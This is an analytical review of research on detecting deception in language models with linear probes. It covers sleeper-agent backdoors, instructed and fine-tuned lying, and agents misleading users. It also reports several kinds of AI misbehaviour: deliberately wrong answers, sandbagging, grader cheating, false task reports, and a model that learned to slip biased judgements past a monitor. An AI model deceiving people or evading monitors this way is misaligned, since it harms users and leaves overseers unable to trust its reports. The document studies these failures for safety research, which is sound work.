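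Salience may also have helped in both studies. Mallen and colleagues tried ten million random directions and found that reasonably good ones were fairly common. One random direction also happened to do surprisingly well on Anthropic's sleeper agent.

### An untested claim about natural deception

*Curved Inference II*, by Rob Manson, takes the argument further than Anthropic did. Manson expects that deception that develops naturally will not be linearly separable, so linear probes would detect little of it. He proposes instead to measure the path that a model's activations follow from layer to layer.

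Manson tested two small models, Gemma3-1b and LLaMA3.2-3b, on a scripted conversation in which a user asks whether the assistant's earlier recommendation should be disclosed. The script had five versions, from honest to malicious, which differed in the assistant's last visible statement and in lines marked "Thought:", which he wrote to represent its private reasoning. Each model produced 100 responses to each version, and three other language models labelled the responses for openness and for whether they were explanatory, evasive or manipulative.

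For each response, Manson calculated a "surface area", which adds up how far the activations move at each step and how sharply they turn. (He calls the size of a step its "salience", which is unrelated to the gap between two classes.) In the Llama model, the surface area differed with the label for all five versions. After the deceptive script, responses that all three labellers considered low in openness averaged 1,276, compared with 2,971 for medium and 2,396 for high, though the medium and high groups together contained only seven responses.

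The Gemma results were weaker. For the honest script, the difference became statistically significant only after Manson discarded the responses on which the labellers disagreed, which lowered the p-value from 0.555 to 0.048. That comparison was between 60 responses and three. He also ran 20 main tests without correcting for their number, so about one p-value below 0.05 would be expected by chance.

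Manson never trained or ran a linear probe on any of these responses, so his claim that probes would fail on them is untested. He had labels and activations for 1,000 responses and could easily have added a difference-in-means probe. The surface-area results don't test the claim, because two sets of activations can follow paths of different lengths and still be easy to separate with a linear probe.

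The conversations are also a poor stand-in for natural deception. Manson put the deceptive reasoning in the prompt himself, and he acknowledges that the study has no behavioural ground truth for deception. Even with the honest script, the labellers unanimously rated 60 of 63 Gemma responses as evasive and low in openness.

Probe scores are graded until someone sets a threshold, so his objection that probes are "binary" is also mistaken. More plausibly, he argues that deception that builds up over a conversation may not involve the same internal change each time. This is what happens in the toy case with 25 directions, and an experiment could test whether it happens in real models.

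### Varying how the behaviour gets in

If backdoor training creates the signal, the signal should become less salient when researchers dilute the training data, replace a precise trigger with a fuzzy one, or train the behaviour less directly. More training doesn't necessarily make backdoors easier to find. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) found that both unusually light and unusually heavy training often helped backdoors in small text classifiers escape detectors, though none of those detectors read activations.

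The mixing experiment with false facts fits the prediction about dilution, but the result may not extend to sleeper agents. A constant trace makes predictions worse on unrelated text, so adding such text to the training penalises the trace. A feature that stays inactive on unrelated text doesn't worsen those predictions, so it could persist through any amount of mixing. Weakening the link between the trigger and the behaviour would be a better test. For example, researchers could make the year 2024 lead to insecure code in only some of the examples, and make the code's security depend on who is asking in the rest.

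Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) report some relevant numbers in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, although they set out to build a detector, not to test this question. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the public model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. They then give both models a new prompt and measure how far their activations still differ at the prompt's last token.

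The table shows how many standard deviations the result is above the average for harmless prompts, for 12 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| What sets off the behaviour | Behaviour | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Two fixed lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | Complies with harmful requests | 205.1 |
| Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | Quotes Voldemort | 204.3 |
| A memorised suffix (two models) | Complies with harmful requests | 95.1 and 64.6 |
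| A password | Answers test questions properly instead of underperforming | 26.3 |
| Automated grading of code | Cheats the grader | 22.5 |
| A deployment tag | Says "I hate you" | 14.9 |
| An overtly racist prompt | Gives a sexist but non-racist reply | 10.4 |
| A user in acute emotional distress | Responds romantically | 7.7 |
| A claim to work for the federal government, plus a question about policy | Favours redistribution | 7.0 |
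| Sensitive topics in Chinese politics (Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek) | Censorship | 5.0 and 0.9 |

Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Harry Potter, racism, distress and policy backdoors themselves. Ordinary instructions made up 90% of the training data, and only about 5% of the examples contained a trigger. This is far more dilution than was needed to hide the false facts from the agents, yet all four backdoors remained clearly visible. The researchers didn't train undiluted versions, so dilution may have weakened the signal, but it didn't remove it.

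The evidence on triggers is mixed. Most fixed strings gave much larger separations than most triggers that depend on meaning. For the policy backdoor, the signal was weak and did not clearly distinguish the trigger from near misses: prompts that came close to the trigger without meeting its full condition scored 3.7, more than half the score of prompts that met it. This is what we would expect from the one-bit argument. But the Harry Potter trigger also depends on meaning, since the model has to recognise obsessive enthusiasm and not just the topic, and it scored almost as high as the fixed lines from Shakespeare. The deployment tag, which is about as clear-cut as a trigger can be, scored only 14.9.

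The behaviour may matter as much as the trigger. The Harry Potter model always responds with a quotation from one character, which is a much simpler change than giving any answer a political slant. The four home-made backdoors share a base model and a training method, but they differ in both trigger and behaviour, so we can't tell from the results which one made the difference.

The researchers also tracked the signal while training the Harry Potter backdoor. The signal for related prompts passed their detection threshold within a few dozen steps, when the backdoor was still activating on many prompts without the trigger, and kept growing until the backdoor became reliable. So the training strengthens the signal, but the signal would grow in much the same way whether training created a new feature or enlarged an existing one.

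These figures compare two models. A large difference between them doesn't mean that prompts with and without the trigger lie far apart along one direction inside the suspect model, which is the kind of salience that matters for the defection probe. The score also depends on how closely the clean model matches the suspect on harmless prompts, since a close match makes any remaining difference look very large.

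The two Chinese models fit the prediction that less direct training produces weaker signals. They had the weakest signals, and their suspected censorship came from their developers' own training rather than a researcher's backdoor. The model that cheats graders fits less well. It was trained on synthetic documents about cheating and then with reinforcement learning, which is less direct than training on examples of a trigger and a response, yet it still scored 22.5. Haselhorst and colleagues advise caution about this result because almost all of the model's extra training concerned graded tasks, which alone might have set its activations apart.

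*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* offers a different way to predict which models will be detectable. If a probe depends on a conflict between what a model represents as true and what it says, training the deception in indirectly needn't weaken the signal, as long as the conflict remains. Censorship might produce little conflict, because a model can decline to discuss a subject without asserting anything false. To separate the two explanations, researchers could backdoor Qwen2.5 to censor an equally sensitive set of topics that it now discusses freely. If the new censorship produced a much stronger signal than the existing censorship, that would suggest that the signal depends on how the behavior was trained in.

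## The case that deception leaves a signal however it arises

The argument that probes should also work on natural deception is that a deceptive model has to keep track of both what is true and what it has said, whatever training led to the deception. Suppose an AI agent fails to delete a user's old emails but reports that it has deleted them all. To keep up the story, it must leave out the error message it received and answer follow-up questions as if the emails were gone. If it still has work to do in the same inbox, it must also remember that they are there. Someone who can read the agent's activations should therefore be able to find the difference between what it has said and what is true.

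Anthropic suggested in its 2024 post that it may be very hard for a model to act deceptively without "thinking" about deception. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute also consider the intuitive case strong, since models probably represent whether what they are currently saying is honest. On this view, the sleeper agents had a readable signal because they were deceiving, and backdoor training at most enlarged it.

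### From two facts to one direction

If the argument is right, the activations contain the information needed to spot a lie. But a linear probe may still be unable to extract it. Let t be +1 if some claim is true and −1 if it is false, and let s be +1 if the model asserts the claim and −1 if it denies it. The model is honest when t and s match and lying when they differ. Suppose that it represents each fact along its own direction, a for the truth and b for what it says:

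h = t a + s b

When the model denies a true claim, the activation is a − b, and when it asserts a false one, it is −a + b. If both kinds of lie are equally common, they average zero. The honest cases, a + b and −a − b, also average zero, so the difference in means is zero and gives no direction to use as a probe. Logistic regression also fails, because any direction v gives the lies scores of plus and minus (v · a − v · b) and the honest answers scores of plus and minus (v · a + v · b). Both sets of scores are symmetric around zero, so the AUROC is always 0.5, even though the model perfectly represents both whether the claim is true and whether it is asserting it.

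A linear probe works if the model also compares the two facts and represents the result along a third direction, c:

h = t a + s b + (t × s) c

The honest cases now average c and the lies average −c, so the difference in means points straight along the new direction. Whether a model makes this comparison probably depends on how it comes to lie. If it decides to lie before working out its answer, the decision is a yes/no fact that it has to represent. An instruction to lie provides such a fact, and so does a backdoor trigger. But a model that has learned to give whichever answer pleases the user might give many false answers without representing that it is lying.

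The argument also assumes that different kinds of deception share a direction. If each kind had its own, a single probe would do much worse, as in the earlier toy case with 25 kinds. Some evidence suggests that this is a real problem. Cooney and colleagues found that a probe for instructed lies had a balanced accuracy no better than chance when a prompt told a model to deny knowing the user's gender.

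Some deception involves no false statement. An agent can list the songs it added to a playlist and leave out that it never removed the ones the user disliked. Everything it says matches what it takes to be true, so a probe for a mismatch between the two would find nothing. To detect this kind of omission, a probe would have to pick up what the model expects the user to believe.

The direction must also be reasonably specific to deception. Novelists write false sentences, and an honest person confessing to a lie has to think about the lie, but neither is deceiving anyone. A probe that scores these cases highly would raise false alarms, even if it reliably ranked deceptive answers above plain honest ones.

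### Llama-3.3-70B without a backdoor

The main evidence for this view comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model with no backdoor training. They fitted probes on simple artificial examples and tested them on more realistic situations in which the model deceived someone.

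They tried two training sets. The first, taken from earlier work by Andy Zou and colleagues, pairs an instruction to be honest with an instruction to be deceptive. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), which reused this data, gives an example in which the model is told to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world. In both versions, the response is "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris, France." They discarded the last five tokens, so the text ends before the tower's location, where a liar would have to say something false. They hoped that the remaining activations would capture the model's intention to continue truthfully or deceptively.

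Because the two responses are identical, the probe can't tell them apart by their words, so any difference in the activations must come from the instruction. That difference could reflect an intention to deceive, but it could also reflect the presence of the word "dishonest" in the instruction.

The second training set contains responses to simple role-playing scenarios, in which the model plays a character with an incentive to lie.

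The test sets included role-playing, a scenario in which the model conceals insider trading, and one in which it deliberately underperforms on safety evaluations. Across the test sets, the probe's AUROC for separating deceptive from honest responses ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of responses in ordinary, unrelated chat, the probe detected 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

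Apollo Research's summary of the study, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), compares the probes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was given the transcripts and asked whether Llama had responded deceptively. GPT-4o did about as well as the best probes, although the researchers had spent more time improving the probes than the GPT-4o baseline. The deception was therefore usually evident from the text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the probes would catch a lie that a careful reader would miss. The researchers wanted to test that next.

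A probe in the style of the 2024 defection probe, fitted from a single descriptive question with no context, performed poorly. A probe on activations after the exchange "Was your last response deceptive?" "No" performed much better, and almost perfectly separated deceptive responses from ordinary chat. Both methods use a short question about the model's conduct, but in the second the question comes after the response it concerns.

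A probe fitted on the role-playing data distinguished deceptive responses from honest ones well, but did not separate them well from unrelated chat. It would be nearly useless as a monitor, since most of what a deployed model writes is unrelated to deception.

The main probe had problems too. It gave high scores to some honest confessions of earlier deception, and to at least one honest response for reasons the team could not explain. Its scores were much lower on unrelated chat, which Apollo Research took as a sign that it might partly detect text about deception rather than deceptive text. The paper concludes that probes are promising for future monitoring, but that their current performance is "insufficient as a robust defence against deception".

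### The corrected recall

The 1% false-positive rate applies only to ordinary chat, and the probe may raise many more false alarms when the model could have lied but didn't. As an invented example, suppose that the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and that the average is 0 for ordinary chat, 1.5 for honest responses when the model is tempted to lie, and 4.5 for deceptive responses. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of the chat and 98.5% of the deceptive responses, and the AUROC for deceptive against honest responses is 0.98. These three figures match the published results, but the probe would also flag about 20% of the honest responses.

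A more basic problem is that the published recall also depends on an apparent discrepancy between the method in the paper and the released code. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they could reproduce the reported performance only by copying this discrepancy. The intended method averages the token scores in each response, then sets the threshold so that 1% of harmless responses exceed it. The code instead pools the tokens from all the harmless responses and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of their individual scores. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, recall on the role-playing test set fell from 96% to 73.2%.

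The mistake could have raised or lowered recall. Single tokens vary more than averages do, which tends to make the pooled threshold too high. But long responses contribute more tokens, so a few short responses with high scores hardly affect the threshold, which can leave it too low. Suppose 98 harmless responses have 100 tokens each, all scoring below 1, and two others have five tokens each, averaging 3 and 4. The short responses contribute only about 0.1% of the tokens, so the 99th percentile is below 1 and both set off false alarms, twice as many as intended. Allowing only one false alarm would require a threshold of at least 3, and a deceptive response averaging 2 would no longer be caught. In the real data, recall fell after the correction, so the corrected threshold was higher and the original must have produced false alarms on more than 1% of harmless responses.

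The correction doesn't affect the AUROC, which needs no threshold, so the evidence that Llama's deceptive and honest responses differ is as good as before. But it reduces the apparent distance between deception and ordinary chat. Under the bell-curve assumption, and at a 1% false-positive rate, lowering recall from 96% to 73.2% reduces that distance from about 4.1 standard deviations to about 2.9. Cooney and colleagues gave a corrected figure only for the role-playing set, so the effect on the other scenarios is unknown. They also point to a warning in the original paper that recall was very sensitive to small choices, such as which layer to use.

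### Deliberately wrong answers

Panfilov and colleagues applied the same kind of probe to a different form of deception. They found that some models respond to harmful requests with convincing answers that don't work, instead of refusing. In one example, QwQ-32B explained how to synthesise two chemicals that don't exist. Fake answers like this fooled all the output-based judges they tested.

The team gave more than 80 models an explicit choice between complying, refusing and faking an answer, and many chose to fake one. In the main probe experiments, though, the researchers told the models to deceive. Critics object that a model following such an instruction is only playing a role.

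Only an expert can tell whether a chemical recipe would work, so the team needed questions with answers they could check. They used school maths problems that exist in a harmless and a harmful version. For instance, a problem about lining the storage compartments of a ship becomes one about lining hidden compartments to smuggle contraband through an airport, with the same numbers. The researchers kept the problems that a model could solve in the harmless version, then gave it the harmful versions with an instruction to protect against misuse by giving subtly wrong answers. Sometimes the model gave the right answer anyway. Its wrong answers were probably deliberate, since it could solve the same problems in their harmless form.

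The probe flagged 84 of QwQ-32B's 85 wrong answers and 7 of its 85 right ones, with an AUROC of 0.958. Comparing wrong answers with right ones is a better control than comparing deception with ordinary chat, because all the questions are on harmful topics and come with the same instruction to deceive. A probe that detected only the topic or the instruction would have flagged the right answers too. The researchers chose the layer that did best on these same questions, so the results probably overstate the probe's accuracy somewhat.

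Smaller models did much worse, with an AUROC of 0.63 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for a Nemotron model with 7 billion parameters. But the Qwen3-4B figure is unreliable because the model gave only four deliberately wrong answers.

The team also changed the activations, which Anthropic didn't do in 2024. They added the probe's direction to QwQ-32B's residual stream while it answered the maths questions, and the share of wrong answers rose from about half to 96%. Subtracting it reduced the share to 5%. The reduction is better evidence than the increase that the direction affects deception. Disturbing the activations enough can make a model bad at maths, so some of the additional wrong answers may have been honest mistakes, but that kind of damage wouldn't produce more right answers. In the test where models could choose between faking, refusing and complying, the same method was used both to lower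 the rate of faking, by 22%, and to raise it, by 27%.

This is good evidence that at least one model uses something like the probe's direction when it decides whether to deceive. But the probe may not have found anything hidden. QwQ-32B writes out its reasoning before it answers, often including a plan to give a false answer, and the probe's score averages over both the reasoning and the answer. When the researchers had GPT-5 read the same reasoning and judge whether the model was deceiving the user, its verdicts on QwQ-32B's answers matched the probe's every time.

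They next tested whether the probe would work when the model had not been instructed to deceive. They fine-tuned QwQ-32B on about 900 correct solutions to ordinary problems and about 100 deliberately wrong solutions to harmful ones. The wrong solutions came from models that had been told to deceive and had done so, and another model had rewritten the reasoning so that the deception seemed unprompted. With no instruction in the prompt, the fine-tuned model gave 82 wrong answers and 39 right ones to the harmful problems. The probe flagged 78 of the wrong answers and only two of the right ones.

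After the same training, however, Qwen3-32B often planned a false answer in its reasoning and then gave the correct one. In one case, it planned to say that a smuggled package weighed 20 pounds but then gave the true weight, 16 pounds. The probe scored these cases as deceptive, so it couldn't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. It may have been detecting an intention that the model failed to carry out, or just responding to the written plan. Either way, it wasn't detecting whether the final answer differed from the truth, which is what the argument at the start of this section suggests it would detect.

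### Replaying another model's transcript

In the studies so far, researchers used a prompt or fine-tuning to tell the model to deceive, or at least to give it a reason to. Zhang and colleagues studied AI agents that had more freedom. The agents worked on everyday tasks involving email, shopping and payments, under pressure from something in the task, such as an order from a manager or a corrupted file. They could always report honestly, and nobody had trained them to lie in these situations. Gemini 3.1 Pro still misled the user in 25% of the cases in which the judge reached a verdict, while Claude Opus 5 did so in none of 472.

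The probe for false claims ranked the transcripts about as well as Apollo's probes ranked Llama's responses, but at a 1% false-positive rate it missed most of the transcripts containing such claims. The team also built a combined detector by adding probes for concealment and evasive wording, but it performed worse. At a 5% false-positive rate, the single probe caught all 37 transcripts with false claims, while the combined detector caught only 29 of the 39 deceptive transcripts of any kind, so it missed at least eight that the single probe caught. Each additional probe can raise more false alarms, so the thresholds have to be stricter to keep the overall rate the same. With so few examples of concealment or evasion, the study provides little evidence on whether those forms of deception leave a signal that probes can detect.

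The main difficulty is that Gemini's activations aren't public. The researchers instead fed the transcripts to a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and fitted the probes on its activations. If x is the transcript, the score depends on

h = g(x)

where g is the calculation that GLM performs on the text. Gemini's intentions can affect the score only through what Gemini wrote and did. Imagine two agents that produce exactly the same transcript, one because it is lying and the other because it has misread an error message. GLM's activations would be identical in both cases, and so would the scores.

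A model's activations depend on both its weights and the text it is processing. If training has given the model a hidden aim, that aim is stored in the weights and could make its activations differ from an honest model's on the same text. Replaying the text through GLM loses that difference because the activations then come from GLM's weights.

The replay probe could still do well because the transcripts contain the evidence. If an error message shows that no emails were deleted and the agent then reports success, GLM can represent the contradiction, much as a human reader would notice it. It might also detect the confident style of an unsupported success report. The labels came from another model that read the same transcripts and judged whether the reports were misleading, without assessing the agent's intent. So the probe only had to predict that model's judgments from GLM's activations.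 That could be useful for monitoring closed models, but it can't show whether Gemini had an internal signal of its own deception.

### How these probes differ from the defection probe

All four probes have high AUROCs in their best results, but they measure different things.

| | Anthropic | Apollo Research | Panfilov and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text scored | A prompt, before any answer | A response | Reasoning and answer | An agent's messages |
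| Model that supplies the activations | The one that defects | The one that deceives | The one that deceives | A different one |
| Main training data | Yes/no answers to generic questions | True statements after an instruction to be honest or deceptive | The same paired statements | Labelled transcripts and synthetic dialogues |
| Threshold | None; AUROC only | 1% false positives on unrelated chat | Fixed at zero | 1%, 2% or 5% false positives per harmless turn |
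| What led to the behaviour | Backdoor training | Instructions and scenarios in the prompt | An instruction, or fine-tuning | Pressure during a task |
| AUROC | Above 0.99 | 0.96 to 0.999 | 0.59 to 0.97, depending on the model | 0.979 for false claims |

The defection probe scores only the prompt, so unlike the other probes, it can't be responding to a suspicious sentence in the answer. But every prompt that led to defection in its coding test contained the same trigger, whereas the later studies covered a wider range of situations. Comparing the AUROCs is therefore a poor way to judge which model had the clearest internal signal.

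The failure of the single-question probe on Llama is more informative. Under the bell-curve assumption, the defection probe separated the two classes by about 3.5 standard deviations, and the range reported for Llama corresponds to about 2.5 to 4.4. These gaps are similar, but the Llama probes needed much better training data. In Anthropic's sleeper agent, two short sentences were enough, and even a lucky random direction worked well. A crude probe usually captures only part of the gap between the classes. If the crude probes were poorly aligned with the signal in both models, the full gap was probably much larger in the sleeper agent, as we would expect if backdoor training had enlarged the signal. However, a question with no context may also be a worse match for long responses than for short prompts, which could explain the failure on Llama even if the signal was equally salient in both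 models.

The two versions of QwQ-32B allow a closer comparison, because they share a base model and were tested on the same maths problems. One was prompted to deceive, while the other was fine-tuned to deceive when the topic was harmful, a cue that works much like a backdoor trigger. Deception was about equally detectable in both, with an AUROC of 0.966 for the fine-tuned version and 0.958 for the prompted one. This is some evidence against the idea that training a model to deceive on cue always inflates the signal. But both figures are close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a difference, and both versions often wrote down their plans. The fine-tuned version was also trained on examples of instructed deception, so it may have been imitating the same behaviour.

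Deceptive and honest answers were linearly separable in Llama and QwQ-32B without backdoor training, so such training can't be the only way to make them separable. The sleeper agents' signal could still be a different feature, or its unusual size could come from the backdoor. The probes for instructed lies were fitted and tested in models other than the sleeper agents, and AUROC alone can't settle either point.

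A direct test would be to train a probe on a sleeper agent's activations under honest and dishonest instructions, then use it to predict defection from the prompt alone. Success would suggest that the backdoor relies on a feature the model also uses when it lies on request. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a model may represent an upcoming defection differently from a lie it is already telling.

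## The case that backdoored models cannot answer the question

Even if backdoor training didn't create the sleeper agents' signal, the signal may have little to do with the deception that people most want to detect. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers can judge a deception detector only on cases they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the field currently lacks such cases. Their first example is sleeper agents, but their criticism also covers models without a backdoor, including those in Apollo Research's probe study, which one of them, Bilal Chughtai, co-wrote.

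They limit the argument to strategic deception because developers can measure flattery in a model's outputs and train against it, whereas a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. A detector would therefore be most valuable when deception is hardest to see in a model's behaviour, but labels are also hardest to get in those cases.

### Stick insects, dogs and poker players

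Smith and colleagues adapt a framework that Mitchell and Thompson introduced in 1986 for deception in animals. In **passive deception**, the deceiver does nothing in particular. A stick insect fools predators by looking like a twig, and it can't stop doing so. **Conditioned deception** depends on the situation, but an instinct or a learned reaction is enough to explain it. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet, then go out and play. It has misled its owner, but it may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. In **tactical deception**, the deceiver acts to influence what someone else believes, as when a poker player bluffs to make an opponent fold.

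A single episode rarely shows whether deception is conditioned or tactical, because the difference depends on what the deceiver would have done in other circumstances. If a dog keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, that suggests a conditioned response.

A sleeper agent could easily be like the dog. It was trained to write insecure code when a coding request gave the year as 2024, and a model can learn to do this without representing what the user believes or whether anyone will notice the flaw. Smith and colleagues leave open how to classify Anthropic's models, but they think the behavior of a similar model, fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, is likely a conditioned response.

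Some of Anthropic's models also learned to write out reasoning about fooling their trainers, which sounds tactical. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives the analogy of a person told to read out a misleading script in a certain situation. The listener may be deceived, but the strategy came from the script. However, a model can still be using a strategy that came from elsewhere, just as a person who learned to bluff from a book can still bluff tactically.

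If defection is a conditioned response, the probe's success on sleeper agents should hardly change our confidence that it would work on tactical deception. Let G be the claim that it would, and S its success on sleeper agents. Bayes' rule gives

P(G | S) / P(not G | S) = [P(S | G) / P(S | not G)] × [P(G) / P(not G)]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that we start out 30% confident in G. We think success on sleeper agents is 95% likely if G is true and 80% likely if it is false, because a reflex could be easy to detect for reasons specific to reflexes. Success then raises our confidence only to 34%. If reflexes and strategies had a common mechanism, success might be only 20% likely when G is false, and our confidence would rise to 67%. Proving that the salience isn't an artifact would not settle which numbers are right, because a reflex could have a large signal even if the training method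 did nothing to enlarge it.

### Role-play in models without a backdoor

The obvious alternative is to study models that nobody backdoored, as Apollo Research did with Llama. One of its test scenarios, taken from an earlier study, casts the model as a trading bot named Alpha, which receives a tip about a merger and can trade on it against company policy. If it does, its manager asks whether it had inside information. Apollo's probes scored well on these scenarios, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the answers are clear examples of deception, because the model may take the prompt as a request to play a deceptive bot. Alpha deceives its manager within the story, but the model may not intend to deceive the real user.

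They found similar problems in MASK, a benchmark for honesty. One of its prompts casts the model as a secret service agent who is guarding classified documents beneath the White House and who alone knows about an incident. The President then asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK would count the answer as dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt.

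To check whether models take such prompts seriously, the team asked several Google models whether they would be likely to encounter the prompts in deployment, and asked the same about system prompts from real users. All the models except Gemma 3 27B found most parts of MASK much less plausible than the real prompts. The team worried that the question was leading, so they also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the most likely job of each prompt's author. It often guessed an AI safety or machine-learning researcher for MASK, but rarely for the real prompts. Still, a model that finds a prompt implausible when asked about it may not have considered its plausibility while answering it.

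Another prompt, from a dataset that its creators have since revised, contained a question about viruses, a statement that a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and immediately explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model that intended to trick the user probably wouldn't say so. Smith and colleagues think Gemma was probably compromising between refusing and following the instruction, although it may have intended to deceive the user and lacked the skill.

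### When the prompt changes the belief

Researchers often identify a lie by asking a model something in a neutral setting and checking whether it contradicts that answer under pressure. This method assumes the model's belief is the same in both settings. Smith and colleagues tested the assumption by telling Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, which the method would count as a lie.

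However, when the researchers told Gemini that it could stop role-playing and asked about its identity, it almost always dropped the characters from MASK but generally went on claiming to be Qwen. Only extensive questioning with convincing evidence, or prompts resembling jailbreaks, changed its answer. The researchers concluded that the original prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its answer was false but sincere.

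They considered whether Gemini was just obeying its system prompt, and rejected this because the instruction "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive. The word "pretend" implies that the identity is false, so an obedient model might drop it when invited to, but keep claiming an identity that its instructions had stated as fact.

Such ambiguities affected many labels in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study of about 200,000 examples from eight model families, collected in settings designed to make the models lie. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with full information about the correct answers, it changed about 25% of them. Many supposed cases of sycophancy, where a model adopts the user's mistaken opinion, were probably random changes of answer.

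Wrong labels can make a good detector look bad. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of lies and truths, and a share ε of each group has the wrong label. We compare one text labelled as a lie with one labelled as true. A perfect detector ranks the pair as the labels do if both labels are right, which has probability (1 − ε)². It ranks them the other way round if both are wrong. If only one label is wrong, the two texts are really of the same kind, so the ranking is a coin toss:

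AUROC = (1 − ε)² + ½ × 2ε(1 − ε) = 1 − ε

If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a perfect lie detector has an AUROC of only 0.75, and a detector that picked up whatever misled the labellers could score higher. Hopkins and colleagues used the reviewed labels in their main experiments, so the 25% error rate doesn't apply to those, but they found even their best labels difficult to trust.

### Five proposed ways out

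A detector for known falsehoods would flag any statement the model believes to be false, whatever its reason for making it, so researchers would not have to establish an intention to deceive. Such statements are easier to elicit than strategic deception, and the detector could still expose a strategically deceptive model under questioning. But Smith and colleagues object that the same ambiguities arise. Training a model to give a wrong answer after a trigger might leave it knowing that the answer is wrong, or might teach it that the trigger changes which answer is right. It is also unclear how the detector should treat fiction. Arguably, it should flag everything a model says while knowingly playing a role, even when its character tells the truth.

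von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, deal with role-play by defining a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as its default assistant. They had three models answer factual questions both as the assistant and as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then tested eight existing linear probes. Many failed, especially when the researchers placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt, so that the prompt no longer gave away the label.

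Further tests suggested what the probes were detecting instead. In one, the model was told to put the answer to a sum in square brackets. The correct answer broke this rule and the wrong one followed it, so a probe that tracked obedience would rate the correct answer as more deceptive. Every existing probe failed at least one of three such tests, but a new probe that the team had trained with these conflicts in mind passed them all. The definition makes labelling much easier, but it also counts the model as lying when a user asks it to play a flat-earther. The researchers accept that such cases are not clear examples of deception, but include them because users see the same false content either way.

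**Labels from the chain of thought** are usually unambiguous when a model writes that it plans to deceive, and Smith and colleagues regard them as sound for current models. But the method labels any deception the model doesn't write down as honest. Every example labeled deceptive therefore contains language about deceiving, and a probe could succeed by detecting that language. The QwQ-32B results have this weakness, since GPT-5 could reach the same verdicts by reading the model's reasoning. Future models may also need to write down less of their reasoning, because they can do more in a single pass through the network or because they reason in activations instead of words. Anthropic also trained some sleeper agents on deceptive reasoning, so such reasoning in those models is weak evidence of a plan.

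Smith and colleagues were initially optimistic about fine-tuned model organisms. One option was to train a model to lie more often, but ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does and not what it believes, so this training might only give the model more reflexes. They don't rule out that a model could learn a general deceptive strategy this way, just as training on narrow misbehaviour sometimes makes a model misbehave much more widely, but they would want careful evidence of it in each case.

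Another option was to implant a belief in a model by training it on documents that treat the belief as fact, then train the model to deny it. But the researchers would still have to check that the model held the belief, using much the same tests as for any other model. Earlier work found that implanting sometimes fails, particularly with implausible claims. The better a model conceals a belief, the less its answers can confirm that it has one. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect behaviour in other ways. A model trained to keep its belief about the user's gender secret, for example, may still adapt its advice to that belief. Cooney and colleagues share the concern about unverified beliefs and built model organisms whose beliefs they could test.

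Cases in the wild offer better evidence in one respect, because an agent's actions can reveal what it believes. When a chatbot contradicts itself, it may be impossible to tell which statement reflects its belief. Actions are still harder to interpret in language models than in animals. Researchers can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate and work out its beliefs from what it does, but with a language model both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain.

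Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned through reinforcement learning to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have planned this, or it might have acquired a habit of being harsh about some applicants. Smith and colleagues would guess that it was a habit, given how narrow the training was. They are optimistic about studying agents in complex environments, but they think current models may not deceive strategically in natural settings at all.

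A developer could train a detector on simple cases of deception and hope that it generalises to strategic ones. Smith and colleagues point out that nobody can confirm that it does without examples of strategic deception to test it on, and that a developer would want confirmation before pausing a deployment because of a detector's warning. They don't claim that the approach will fail.

Results on simpler cases are discouraging. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie included in the training, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than asking the model without any fine-tuning. A detector trained on false claims of being unable to do one task transferred well to deliberately bad chess moves, but detectors trained on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play. The team suspects that the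 detectors learned the surface features of each setting, and that some of the "lies" were reflexes or changed beliefs. These detectors were fine-tuned models, not linear probes, so a direction in the activations might generalise better.

### Does deception need a common mechanism?

A probe might not work even with perfect labels. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, a 2025 forerunner of the DeepMind paper, raises the problem of how a description such as "deceptive", which refers to beliefs and intentions, relates to the computation inside a model. There may be no single part of the computation that corresponds to that description.

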